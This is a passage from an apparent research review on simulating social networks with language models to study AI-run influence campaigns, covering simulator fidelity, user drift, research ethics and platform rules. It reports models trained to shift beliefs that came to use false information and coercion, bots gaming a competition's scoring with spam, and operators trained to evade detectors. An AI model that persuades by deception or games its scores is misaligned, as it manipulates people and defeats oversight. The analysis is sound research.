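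The simulator mostly objected to false claims, whoever had made them, and sometimes argued against the opinion it had been assigned. Real users cared more about whether the chatbot agreed with them. A network of such simulated users might therefore resist a false rumour that many real people would accept because it suited them.

Other simulators did better at this. One running on Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4 percent of challenges and 23.6 percent of endorsements, so it argued more when challenged but far too much overall. Huang used language models to decide which replies counted as pushback and which claims were correct, and did not randomly assign the chatbot's challenges. The study still shows that researchers should measure how simulated users respond to a change as well as how they behave on average.

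### PersuasionTrace

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured people's beliefs throughout a conversation, not only before and after it. In its system, PersuasionTrace, people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argues for the other side. In the standard version, GPT-5 sends four messages, and people rate their agreement again after each one.

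The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups: 44 in which people barely changed their views, and 40 in which they changed them substantially early on and then partly reverted. A simulator that shifted everyone's views by the same moderate amount could match the average result while resembling neither group.

Moore and colleagues compared real people with three kinds of simulated target. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second also received a description of how certain beliefs were connected. The third, a *Bayesian* target, stored its beliefs as probabilities and updated them by a rule.

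For example, the Bayesian target might have to respond to the claim that social media are making people stupid. Its agreement with the claim would be linked to related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce people's attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments, identifies which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and scores how much each relies on logic, emotion or authority. A program then raises or lowers the probability of each affected belief, depending partly on which kind of appeal works on that target. Finally, the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

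The table compares the targets on several tests. Lower *replay error* is better. In *bare assertion*, the persuader repeats that the claim is true or false without giving a reason.

| Target | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Replay error | Extra movement from bare assertion, compared with GPT-5's arguments | Rank of bare assertion among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 | – | – |
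| Bayesian target | 81.3 | 0.143 | −0.069 | 6th |
| Ordinary prompt | 64.7 | 0.145 | +0.076 | 2nd |
| Prompt describing linked beliefs | 64.2 | 0.145 | +0.098 | 1st |

Another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. The difference between 81.3 and 80.0 is not significant, so GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian target and real people about equally. It may have based its scores on signs of humanity that don't matter much for persuasion, such as a consistent line of argument. Human judges might have scored the conversations differently, but they too could only have judged whether a target seemed human.

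The replay test used human data more directly. The researchers gave each simulated target starting beliefs similar to those of a real person, then compared its final beliefs with those of another real person who had started from a similar position. All three simulators had nearly the same error, which was slightly lower than the error from using one real person to predict another. A simulator can do better on this measure without being more realistic than a person, because real people vary and a target that always gives a middling answer can be closer to them on average. The test covered only one claim, and Moore and colleagues describe it as a pilot.

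The results for bare assertion are more worrying. In one case, a target with an ordinary prompt almost completely rejected the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left the target's agreement at 3 out of 100, while bare assertion raised it to 92. The human participants did not face this tactic, so we don't know exactly how they would have responded, but it is hard to believe that many would have shifted this much.

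The best persuader therefore depended on the simulator. The researchers tested bare assertion and five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bare assertion was more persuasive than four of the models on targets with an ordinary prompt and than all five on targets whose prompt described linked beliefs, but it came last on the Bayesian target. Gemini also looked much less persuasive on the Bayesian target than on the other two.

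Differences between how simulated and real people respond are a serious problem for research on influence campaigns. Operator agents that practise on ordinary prompted models could learn to repeat slogans, and a defence designed to stop those slogans might do little against tactics that work on real people. More realistic simulated people would fix this, but they would also teach operators which tactics work on real people.

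The Bayesian target resisted bare assertion and was about as easy to persuade in favor of a claim as against it, which makes it the most promising of the three. But the researchers had to build a separate network of beliefs for each claim. They also didn't try to model trust between people, threats to a person's identity or other social influences, which matter a great deal on a social network.

### User drift

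Even a simple comparison between two messages can go wrong in a simulation, because changing the message can also change the person the model simulates. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*.

In a real experiment, researchers assign people to messages at random, so the groups that see each message are similar on average, and the message can't change who people were before they read it. In a simulation, a prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves out almost everything about the person, and the model fills in the rest based on the other text it is given. Lin and colleagues give the example of two AI health coaches. If one talks about exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. If the other talks in general terms, the same prompt may produce someone less active. A difference in the two users' satisfaction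 could then come from the users instead of the coaches.

The same could happen in a simulated influence campaign. Suppose a prompt leaves open whether a user is deeply suspicious of government. Suppose also that 40 percent of suspicious users and 10 percent of the others agree that public institutions are corrupt, and that nothing they read changes their minds.

With a neutral feed, the model plays a suspicious user half the time, so overall agreement is:

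0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

With a feed full of posts attacking public institutions, the model infers that the user is probably the kind of person who follows such accounts. It now plays a suspicious user 70 percent of the time:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

The campaign appears to have raised agreement by 6 percentage points, even though it persuaded nobody. The false effect equals the change in the mix of users (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in agreement between them (30 percentage points). More generally, Lin and colleagues show that:

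measured effect = true effect + effect of user drift

Drift can also hide a real effect. Running the simulation more times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias that drift causes.

Lin and colleagues test for drift by asking simulated users about traits the message should not be able to change, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these *negative controls*. The researchers ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next. If the answers differ between the two messages, the model is probably simulating different people.

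They measure this difference by adding up the sizes of the changes in the share of users who gave each answer, then dividing by two. In the example above, suspicious users rise from 50 to 70 percent and other users fall from 50 to 30 percent, so the result is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. A value of 0 would mean the mix had not changed, but random variation produces a value somewhat above 0 even without drift.

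In one test, simulated users read a statement that border security should be either a high or a low priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. Their answers to control questions also drifted with the statement. Some were imperfect controls because they asked about other policies, such as climate change, and a political statement might slightly affect a real person's answers to those. But others asked about race and citizenship, which the statement should not affect. In tests with chatbots that recommended books and films, the amount of drift varied a lot between models.

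Lin and colleagues address this problem by leaving less for the model to fill in. They ask simulated users for more details about themselves after each message, choose one of the answers at random, and add it to the user's description under both messages. They rerun the experiment and repeat the process until the control answers differ less.

Adding details about the user usually reduced drift, but adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made it worse. Details related to the topic worked better, such as whether the user worked in an industry that often employs immigrants. This fits Pohl and colleagues' finding that a person's existing opinion on a topic is more useful to a simulator than demographics.

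The remedy had little effect on one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, in the chatbot tests. It also can't guarantee that it removes all drift, since nobody can specify everything about a person, and control questions can miss the traits that matter. Each added detail may make the simulated population less representative. Even without any drift, a simulator could be wrong about how people respond.

Lin and colleagues did not test simulated networks, where the problem may be worse because users keep reading new posts. Buitrago López and colleagues' simulator seems especially prone to it, since it prompts the model for a user's opinion after showing it every post the user has read. IO Factory avoids part of the problem because it updates a stored opinion with a formula, but drift could still affect what its simulated users write and share. Both teams could check for drift by asking their simulated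 users a few control questions at the end of runs with and without a campaign.

### How much fidelity each question needs

How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on its purpose. The table lists what simulated users need to get right for several kinds of research, and the main reason to doubt that they do in each case.

| Research question | What simulated users need to get right | Main reason for doubt |
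|---|---|---|
| How do operator agents coordinate? | Replies and shares realistic enough for operators to react to | Operators may adapt to an audience that is too easily impressed |
| Can software detect a campaign? | The variety in what ordinary people post, and when | Simulated Telegram channels were about 40 times too similar |
| Which of two messages is more persuasive? | The order in which people would rank them | Rankings depend on the simulator |
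| Which defence works best? | Who sees and shares a message, and how influence spreads | The Facebook replication had far too little spread between users |
| How far would a campaign shift opinion? | The size of the effect on people | The direct effect in the Facebook replication was ten times too large |

Research on how operators coordinate needs the least realistic audience, because operators can show that they can coordinate even with a crudely simulated one. To learn whether they would coordinate the same way on a real platform, researchers need simulated people who like, share and ignore posts at roughly realistic rates, but whose opinions don't have to change realistically.

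Defences are harder to test, even when researchers only want to know which of two works better. In the Facebook replication, the simulation underestimated influence between friends. A defence that stopped all influence between users but left a message's direct effect intact would have prevented about 30 percent of the social message's total effect in the simulation, but 82 percent on Facebook. A researcher relying on the simulation might therefore choose a defence that blocks the original messages, when stopping their spread would do more good. Messages about voting are not manipulation, but the same error could mislead researchers studying a real manipulation campaign.

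Estimating how many people a campaign would persuade requires the most accurate simulation, and no simulator described here has been shown to be accurate enough. Researchers could improve such estimates by correcting them with human data, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls statistical calibration. Suppose they test 1,000 posts on simulated users, whose opinions shift by 5 points on average. They also show 50 of these posts, chosen at random, to people who have agreed to take part. If those 50 posts shift simulated opinions by 4 points and real opinions by 1, the simulator overestimates the effect by 3 points, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 posts is 2 points.

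The correction would remove the simulator's average error, but the simulation would add useful information only if the posts it ranked higher also tended to work better on people. If its rankings are unrelated to people's, as Pohl and colleagues found for comments from r/changemyview, researchers would learn about as much from the 50 human tests alone. The correction also applies only to posts and people like those in the human sample. It can't show what would happen if a thousand coordinated accounts argued for the same view for months, because nobody has tested that on people who consented to the test.

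## Consent and platform rules once the users are simulated

A simulated network solves the worst ethical problem with covert experiments, which is that they deceive real people, even if its simulated users are unrealistic. In the Reddit experiment, an AI account told real people that it had survived rape. In a simulation, the same lie reaches only other language models, so it deceives nobody, assuming language models can't be wronged in this way.

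But most simulations still use real people's posts, which researchers have to get from a platform. The table lists the main objections to the Reddit experiment and how far a simulation resolves each one.

| Objection to the Reddit experiment | What simulation does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Users had not agreed to take part | Removes the objection for the audience | People whose posts go into the simulation may not have agreed to that |
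| AI accounts lied about who they were | Removes the objection | Nothing, if the fake posts stay inside the simulation |
| Researchers profiled users from their old comments | Reduces the objection | Researchers may infer real users' politics or personality to create personas |
| Fake members intruded on a community | Reduces the objection | Members may not want their community copied |
| The accounts broke forum and platform rules | Removes the breach of rules on bots and impersonation | Rules on collecting posts, and the model provider's own rules |

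Simulation can also allow a better test of deception. Li and colleagues showed some simulated users news posts under the names of celebrities, taken from the ten most-followed English-language accounts on X. Other simulated users saw the same posts in the same positions, under the names of the news organisations that wrote them. The celebrity version raised engagement with news from about 0.23 to 0.35 actions per step. Running this test on the real X would have meant impersonating celebrities. The Zurich experiment lied to real people without including such a comparison.

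### Claims that simulation avoids the ethical problem

In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues conclude that their study raises "no major ethical considerations" because it had no human participants, it didn't alter a live platform, its personas were synthetic, and the posts in its simulated feeds were public.

The first three reasons are good, but the fourth is weaker. The researchers collected 477,480 posts from X with a tool from Apify, a commercial scraping service. After filtering these and adding posts from news outlets, they had material from 12,103 accounts. Their ethics statement doesn't mention the scraper. Still, the simulated users only read these posts and did not imitate the people who wrote them, so those people have little to complain about. X might have a stronger complaint, because its terms forbid scraping without written permission.

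*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, makes a similar claim about a different kind of study. Roy writes that using models as the audience "sidesteps the significant ethical concerns" of exposing people to harmful or misleading content. Roy had language models argue for statements from tweets about the war in Ukraine and measured how far other models, called "skeptics", changed their answers. With about 1,500 statements, 18 personas and five questions per statement, this took 135,000 prompts per model.

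That is correct, and it would have been hard to justify showing people so much propaganda. But Roy's other reason for not using people, the work of obtaining ethical clearance, is a matter of convenience. The thesis also treats whether the skeptics respond as people do as outside its scope, so Roy avoided the ethical problem partly by not studying how people respond.

### Real people's data inside simulations

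Orlando and colleagues gave each of the 40 ordinary users in their simulated campaign a name and a background summary derived from a dataset of tweets about the 2020 US election. Yet they write in their ethical statement that the study relied only on simulated agents and synthetic data and involved no personally identifiable information.

The names may be synthetic, if the researchers invented them, but "synthetic data" is not an accurate description of the summaries. They describe the politics of real people, and a detailed one could let somebody who knew an account recognise it. The Zurich researchers profiled people in a similar way, but they used each profile to argue with the person it described. Orlando and colleagues exposed only a rough copy of the person to the campaign, which is much less objectionable.

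Münker and colleagues went further by training models to write like particular users of X. Their English data began with 930,000 posts by members of Congress and 17.8 million replies from ordinary users, which they narrowed to the most active accounts. They acknowledge that these people "did not provide explicit informed consent" for a model to reproduce how they communicate, and warn that such a model could fabricate convincing posts and damage someone's reputation. People who later delete their posts can't easily remove them from a model already trained on them.

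For these reasons, Münker and colleagues say they decided not to publish the dataset or the models of individual users, although earlier in the same paper they promise to release the data after acceptance. Keeping the data private protects the users but makes the results harder to check.

They also argue that the problem is unavoidable. Findings from a simulation apply to the real world only if researchers have shown that the simulation is realistic, and they can show this only by comparing it with real individuals. A synthetic persona that passes this test is again a close replica of a real user. Researchers therefore can't show that a simulation is realistic without using real people's data.

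The last step of this argument is doubtful. A simulated population could show the same range of responses as a real one even if none of its members matched a particular person, just as a traffic model can be accurate without copying anyone's commute. More importantly, the argument shows that researchers need data from real people, but not that they have to take it without asking. They could recruit people who agree to donate their old posts and let a model imitate them. Pohl and colleagues' simulated readers, for example, were based on 391 people who had answered questions for the study. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and their conversations include replies from people who did not volunteer.

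Schneider and colleagues tried to reduce the privacy risk instead. They simulated 30 users discussing climate change. To avoid sampling the attributes of observed users, they had a language model write the personas from a collection of real online discussions. The personas cover only what the model could infer from the text: role, opinion on the topic, communication style and a general description. They leave out age, sex, race and education, which anonymous users often don't reveal. This probably makes a persona harder to trace to one account, depending on how closely the model follows its sources. Researchers could check by asking someone with a search engine to trace the personas to the originals.

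The privacy problem also grows as simulations improve. A crude simulation can use invented users, but a team that wants to match how a particular community behaves will want that community's posts. The most useful simulations may therefore have the users who most resemble real people.

### Platform rules on collecting posts

Reddit's rules against fake accounts don't affect a simulation that never posts on the site, but its rules on data do. The User Agreement that Reddit (2024) submitted to California's attorney general took effect in September 2024. It covers Reddit's website and its APIs, which other software uses to request data, and forbids scraping without Reddit's written consent.

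Reddit allows some research. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* reports that the company set up a forum for researchers in 2024 and worked with OpenMined, a privacy organisation, to support them, while requiring commercial users to sign a contract. But Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in August that Reddit's earlier API changes, though aimed at large AI companies, had limited researchers' access.

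Access has since become harder. Reddit decided to block the Internet Archive from saving almost anything except Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had been scraping the archived copies (Willison, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, 2025). In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that Reddit was further restricting its public API and making third-party apps move to its own developer platform. Reddit has also sued Perplexity and three scraping firms, accusing them of getting around security measures (Perlman, *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity*, 2026).

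A university team that scrapes Reddit for a simulation would therefore break the company's rules, as the Zurich researchers did, but a careful academic study would wrong users much less. The Zurich researchers broke a rule against impersonation, which mainly protects users from being deceived. The rule against scraping gives users some privacy, but it also protects Reddit's income from selling access to what they wrote. Researchers who break it could still face legal action, and their university might reasonably forbid it.

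The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to let qualifying researchers use publicly visible data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections and public debate. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that isn't public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it obstructed researchers' access to public data and its terms barred them from scraping.

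These rights apply only to very large platforms, and as of Lofgren's letter in August 2024, the EU had not designated Reddit as one. The Act also gives researchers access to data but does not authorise them to run fake accounts, so it is much more useful for building a simulation than for running a covert experiment.

Poor access to data can make simulations less accurate as well as less lawful. Orlando and colleagues used accounts from 2020, Münker and colleagues used posts from the first half of 2023, and Li and colleagues dated every post in their simulated feeds to early May 2023. Old datasets are easier to get, but the people in them had not yet learned to suspect that a stranger online might be an AI.

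### Model providers' rules

The language model's developer may also forbid some of what a simulation requires. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3, the model that Orlando and colleagues used, bans creating disinformation and generating fake online engagement. Their study probably complied, because the operators promoted a candidate only to other agents and nothing appeared online. A simulated campaign that spread invented scandals would be harder to reconcile with the disinformation ban, even if no person read them.

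Whether a provider can enforce such a ban depends on where the model runs. Orlando and colleagues ran Llama on their own hardware, so Meta could not see their prompts. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI could suspend an account it thought was preparing a real campaign.

Researchers running a simulation can truthfully tell the model that no real person will read its posts, whereas the Zurich researchers told theirs that Reddit users had consented when they had not. But somebody planning a real manipulation campaign can make the same claim, and the model has no way to check it. If providers accepted this explanation from everyone, their bans would be easy to evade. They could instead approve particular research teams, but they would then have a say in who studies the dangers of their products.

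### Whether review boards examine simulations

In the United States, a review board would probably have no role in a simulation whose users are entirely invented, because the Common Rule covers research on living people. This is less clear if the simulation uses real users' posts, because the rule also applies when researchers obtain or generate identifiable private information about someone, even if they never contact that person.

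Posts on a public website usually don't count as private, so ethics boards often treat studies of them as outside human-subjects rules. But researchers might infer from a person's posts that they are a conservative who rarely votes, which the person may never have said. A board could decide that the researchers have generated private information, or that any reader could have drawn the same conclusion. European data protection law treats political opinions as a sensitive category, with exceptions for research and for facts that people have clearly made public themselves.

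The ethics statements by Li, Orlando, Münker and their colleagues don't mention a review board. A board may still have seen the projects, since researchers sometimes don't report an exemption. The three teams judged similar material very differently. Researchers are not well placed to judge their own projects, and a short outside review would make these judgements more consistent. A reviewer would mostly need to know whose posts go into the simulation, whether anyone could identify those people, and what the team plans to release.

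### Does simulation make covert experiments unnecessary?

The Zurich researchers' main defence was that they needed people who suspected nothing. This defence fails if a simulation can answer the same question, because deceiving people without their consent is hard to justify when researchers could have learned the same thing without deceiving anyone. The Common Rule reflects the same idea by allowing consent to be waived only when the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

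One objection to simulated users is that a poor simulation can fail to show how people would respond. Roy's thesis, for example, aims partly to find out how well language models persuade "human (or proxy) audiences", but all its evidence comes from the proxies. Its persuasion score also measures how much a skeptic's answers changed but not in which direction, so a skeptic who turned against an argument could score as highly as one who accepted it. Roy also describes an earlier study by Breum and colleagues in which people gave more weight to factual arguments than simulated skeptics did. Someone who wanted to run a covert experiment could fairly say that such results don't answer their question about real users.

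This reply is right about many current simulations, given that the rerun of Facebook's voting experiment made the direct effect ten times too large. But it establishes only that the question is still unanswered, which doesn't entitle researchers to deceive people. Doctors could learn more by secretly infecting healthy patients than from any computer model, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Even if researchers show that deception is necessary, they must also show that the risks are small, that the knowledge is worth having, and that the study respects people's right to refuse, which is impossible in a covert experiment.

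Defenders of covert experiments could respond that ignorance also does harm. People who run influence operations don't ask for consent, so they may learn what works on real users while platforms can only guess. This is a serious point, but how strong it is depends on how much a study would change what platforms do. The Zurich experiment gave platforms little evidence about whether to worry more about good arguments or about lies. A stronger case would need a study that could settle a specific decision, such as whether to spend money on verifying users' identities.

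Researchers also rarely have to choose between a simulation and a covert experiment, since they can run experiments with consent. But experiments with consent can't reproduce an established community whose members don't know a study is taking place. To learn about such communities, researchers may have to study campaigns that platforms have already caught, or accept a less precise answer.

Validating a simulation is a more difficult problem, because it requires human results, and the best comparison for a simulated covert campaign would be a real one. Researchers should first check the simulator against experiments with consent, including those that concealed the persuasion, even if one last covert experiment to calibrate it seems justified. If the simulator predicts the consented results well in several settings, the remaining doubt is mainly about the effect of knowing that a study exists,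 and that effect is probably small.

Researchers could also use results from past covert experiments. For instance, they could simulate r/changemyview and see whether the simulated users respond to the AI comments that the forum's moderators released. That would get some value from the experiment without repeating it. However, treating its results as a standard benchmark could encourage imitators, as the moderators feared publication would. Using the comments the moderators chose to release is easier to defend than using the original experimenters' private data.

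A simulation that can't replace human tests may still reduce the number of people exposed to manipulation in them. Li and colleagues see their simulation as a way to choose promising changes to a news feed before testing them on people, and say that simulated users should supplement human experiments, not replace them. A team with five manipulation tactics might drop three after a simulation and test only two on volunteers. This helps only if the simulator ranks the tactics roughly as tests on people would, because otherwise the team could discard the one that matters most.

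### Who can speak for a community

Researchers can't ask each of r/changemyview's nearly 4 million members whether they accept a study, so they need to know whose permission counts.

Reddit owns the platform and can permit accounts or the use of data under its own terms. But it sells access to users' posts, so its interests differ from theirs. The Next Web reported that Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, which have different purposes and rules.

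Moderators are closer to the members, and Reddit lets them set and enforce each community's rules. This gives them good grounds to refuse a study on the forum's behalf. But they can't consent for everyone, because members didn't elect them and joined a forum where moderators decide what people may post, not who becomes a research subject. Moderators should therefore be able to stop an experiment by refusing it, but their permission should be only one of the conditions for starting it.

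Emergency medicine offers a partial model. US rules allow some trials on patients who are too ill to consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, but researchers must first consult representatives of the community and publicly announce the trial. A forum could similarly announce that AI accounts may appear in the coming year and let members object, though the announcement would make people a little more suspicious. The comparison is limited because emergency patients may benefit from the treatment they receive, unlike the targets of a manipulation test.

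A simulation needs less permission than an experiment on a live platform because no member encounters a fake account. For a large forum, a notice from the moderators and a way for people to exclude their posts would probably be enough. A simulation of political discussion across all of X has no community to consult. But in a small support group for survivors of abuse, a few details could identify someone, and the group could reasonably refuse to let anyone model what persuades its members, even with names removed.

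## The risk of producing a tested manipulation playbook

A support group that refuses to let anyone model what persuades its members is probably more worried about what somebody could do with the results than about the simulation itself. Although a simulated campaign deceives nobody while it runs, researchers who test hundreds of tactics may end up with a *manipulation playbook*, a set of the tactics that did best in tests, which others could reuse.

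### How a simulator becomes a tuning tool

Someone tuning a manipulation campaign on a real platform gets slow, patchy feedback. They can't see what readers believe, readers may report the accounts, and the platform may remove them before any results come in. In a simulator, every run ends with a score, such as the change in average opinion. Another run takes only computing time, and there are no real users to complain. Researchers want these features to compare tactics fairly, but anyone could use them to find the tactics that score best.

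The simplest way to tune is to try many tactics and keep the best. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes messages, gets a reward for those that score well, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. The playbook then exists only in the trained model's internal settings, so a reviewer can't read it as a list before publication.

Tuning can produce manipulation even if nobody asks for it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. One dataset had 1,221 games in which the model could only choose from a fixed set of evidence, so invented evidence was easy to spot. The researchers checked for 11 kinds of misconduct while they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. After training, it used false information, misrepresentation and coercion significantly more often,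 especially when the receiver was hard to persuade. The researchers also explored ways to reduce this, but somebody who wants a playbook has no reason to use them.

A score based on changed opinions therefore doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation, and a team studying honest argument could end up selecting lies. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trade-off when AI systems talked to people. Further training and better prompts increased persuasiveness more than larger models or personalisation did, but also made the systems less accurate.

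According to Olejnik, IO Factory can work towards any shift in a population's views that researchers can model and measure. Its manager agent already adjusts its guidance based on the score. Olejnik describes this as adaptation within one campaign, which is much more limited than training operators across thousands of campaigns. But a team that wanted to train operators this way would already have most of the tools it needed.

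### The fidelity dilemma

Whether tuning in a simulator produces anything useful depends on how well the simulated users match people. Suppose a team writes 100 messages, which would shift real people's opinions by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team then picks the message that does best in the simulator. If simulated and real effects both follow a bell curve, the best of 100 messages will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the simulator's average. Its expected effect on real people is:

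2 + (correlation × 2.5 × 1)

The correlation here is between each message's effect on simulated users and its effect on people.

| Correlation | Expected effect of the chosen message on people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points, the same as a message picked at random |
| 0.3 | 2.75 points |
| 0.8 | 4 points |

The chosen message scores equally well in the simulator in all three cases, so the team can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

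If the correlation is close to zero, researchers have neither a manipulation playbook nor evidence about which messages a platform should worry about. If it is high, they have both. Improving the simulator therefore makes the research more useful to defenders and attackers for the same reason.

Current simulators often seem closer to the bottom of this range. Moore and colleagues found that repeating a claim without any argument was one of the most effective tactics against ordinary prompted targets, but the least effective against their more realistic one. They compare studying an unrealistic target to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

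A method can also fail in a simulator but work on people. In experiments reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders first tried to persuade a perfectly rational bot, and only the humans could do it. In a later experiment, the targets were people acting on their own preferences, and o3 succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the human persuaders. Anyone using the bot to choose a persuader would have discarded the one that did better with people. However, o3's lead was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of that later experiment.

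Tactics can transfer between simulated targets without transferring to people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes PersuArena, a simulator with 120 scenarios whose targets resist for different reasons, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to do. A persuader trained there was also effective on targets that ran on models not used in its training, which makes it less likely that it learned only one model's quirks. But language models learn from similar text and in similar ways, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

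The dilemma is slightly less strict than the formula implies, because the correlation can fall as tuning continues. Researchers usually check a simulator on ordinary messages, but heavy tuning tends to produce strange ones that nobody has checked. A simulator could therefore be accurate enough to compare five plausible posts and still mislead someone who tunes messages against it for thousands of rounds.

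That helps researchers, but attackers don't have to rely on the simulator's top-ranked message. They could try its top twenty on real users, which would be worthwhile even if simulated results correlated only modestly with real ones. Researchers can do the same with volunteers, but only after getting their consent.

### Capture the Narrative

A student competition in Australia is an example of tuning to a simulator's quirks. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes how 108 teams from 18 universities spent four weeks building AI bots to influence a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston.

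The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens, each with a profile of 40 characteristics such as age, job and political views. They read posts and news stories, sometimes changed their opinions, and voted at the end. Each team worked for one of two candidates and could run up to 41 accounts. The teams' bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of the platform's content.

A public leaderboard gave each team two scores. One rewarded likes and reposts. The other was meant to reward changes of opinion, but when a citizen's opinion changed, every team whose posts the citizen had read since the last update got credit. A team could therefore gain by posting more, even if its posts convinced nobody.

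Vassar and colleagues say that most teams favoured volume over subtlety. Of the 44 students who described their strategy afterwards, seven said they had given up on subtle influence and switched to spam once they understood the scoring. This is a poor playbook for a real campaign because mass posting is the easiest tactic for platforms to detect. Vassar and colleagues suggest that a future competition could reward lasting changes of opinion and give less credit for each additional post. That would probably make it a better exercise, but it would also select for tactics that change minds. The more realistic the simulated citizens were, the more useful those tactics would be outside the game.

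The organisers wanted to teach students to recognise manipulation. According to inoculation theory, people who encounter a weakened form of manipulation, or practise it themselves, become better at resisting it. The organisers surveyed 256 students before the competition and 83 afterwards.

Half of the students surveyed afterwards agreed that building a bot for the platform had been easy. Most already knew how to program, and those with no experience of Python found it harder. The students became no more confident that they could spot bots and no more concerned about them. Before the competition, they typically agreed that they would feel guilt, regret and shame about deliberately spreading misinformation. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or disagreed. Their stated views on whether they would build such bots for an employer hardly changed.

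The follow-up survey was small, and two thirds of the original respondents didn't complete it. Vassar and colleagues found that those who dropped out had similar technical skills to those who stayed, but the two groups may have felt differently about misinformation. The study also had no comparison group of students who didn't compete. Some students may have answered the second survey with the game in mind, where feeling no guilt about lying to a simulated citizen is fairly reasonable. The drop in negative feelings was large and consistent enough to worry anyone planning a similar event, but it doesn't show that the students became more willing to deceive people.

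The survey is also weak evidence of whether the students could recognise AI accounts. Asked whether they could tell other teams' bots from the simulated citizens, 27 percent of the students said they couldn't. Vassar and colleagues report 59 percent, but that figure includes the 32 percent who gave a neutral answer. Both kinds of account ran on language models, so even a student who always told them apart might not be able to tell a bot from a person.

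The competition had no phase in which students defended against bots, which may be partly why they didn't feel they had become better at spotting them. Vassar and colleagues plan to add a defense phase and recommend weekly debriefings. Both changes seem worth making before anybody repeats the competition, because the first version gave students practice at manipulation without much evidence that it helped them resist it.

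### Does defensive research escape the dilemma?

Researchers can avoid much of the dilemma if they only want to test software that detects coordinated accounts. They need operators that behave like real AI accounts, but the simulation doesn't need persuadable users. They can use recorded posts in place of simulated users, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram, and leave out the opinion score. The operators then have no measure of persuasion to tune against.

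However, the detector also provides a score. If researchers reward operators for escaping detection, the operators will learn to evade that detector. The results will be more useful to an attacker if the detector resembles the ones that platforms use. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt similarly, by training their accounts to look like a genuine grassroots movement, so defenders need to know how their detectors perform against accounts that try to evade them.

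Defenders have an advantage against attempts to evade detection that they lack against persuasion. A platform can keep its detector secret, so an attacker working in a private simulator has to guess how it works, and the platform can retrain it on the accounts that got through. Nobody can keep human psychology secret or update it after a successful attack. Researchers who publish a detector in full give up some of this advantage, but they also let others find its flaws.

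Research on defences that work by changing people's minds can't avoid this risk. To test a warning label or a correction, researchers need simulated users whose beliefs change realistically. Buitrago López and colleagues, for example, simulated counter-messaging as well as the release and amplification of a narrative. If their simulated users were realistic enough to show which corrections would work on people, they would also show which false narratives would work.

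Another option is to test whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful, without estimating whether it would succeed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, takes this approach on the grounds that experiments on people face ethical obstacles and simulated people are too unrealistic to show what anyone would believe. The results can show a developer whether its safeguards work, and they don't rank tactics by effectiveness. But they can't show a platform which attempts to worry about most.

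### What researchers have released

Researchers have made different choices about what to publish. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) came with public code for a simulated election on a copy of Mastodon, an open-source social network. The system included a dashboard of network activity and repeatedly surveyed the simulated voters, so anyone who ran it could see how the voters' opinions changed.

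Orlando and colleagues also released their code and an interactive dashboard, and printed templates for the agents' instructions in their paper. They write in their ethical statement that the work emphasises aggregate patterns over "actionable prescriptions". Yet the paper also lists the main strategies that the operators agreed on, with quotations. Publishing these strategies probably did little harm, because they closely resembled ones that other researchers had already described in real campaigns. It would have been a more serious problem if the operators had found new ones.

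In *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents*, Nasim, Gilani and colleagues (2025) were more cautious. In their simulator, one agent spreads misinformation in a fictional country and another tries to counter it. They promised to make the simulator openly available but withheld the detailed prompts "to prevent misuse". This is a fairly weak safeguard, since prompts are the easiest part of such a system to replace, and users can choose their own language model and upload their own network. Withholding the prompts also makes the results harder to reproduce, because small changes in wording can alter how agents behave.

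The simulator may not need much protection, because the language model that writes each message also determines how powerful the message is. A playbook from this system would therefore mostly record how models rate their own writing.

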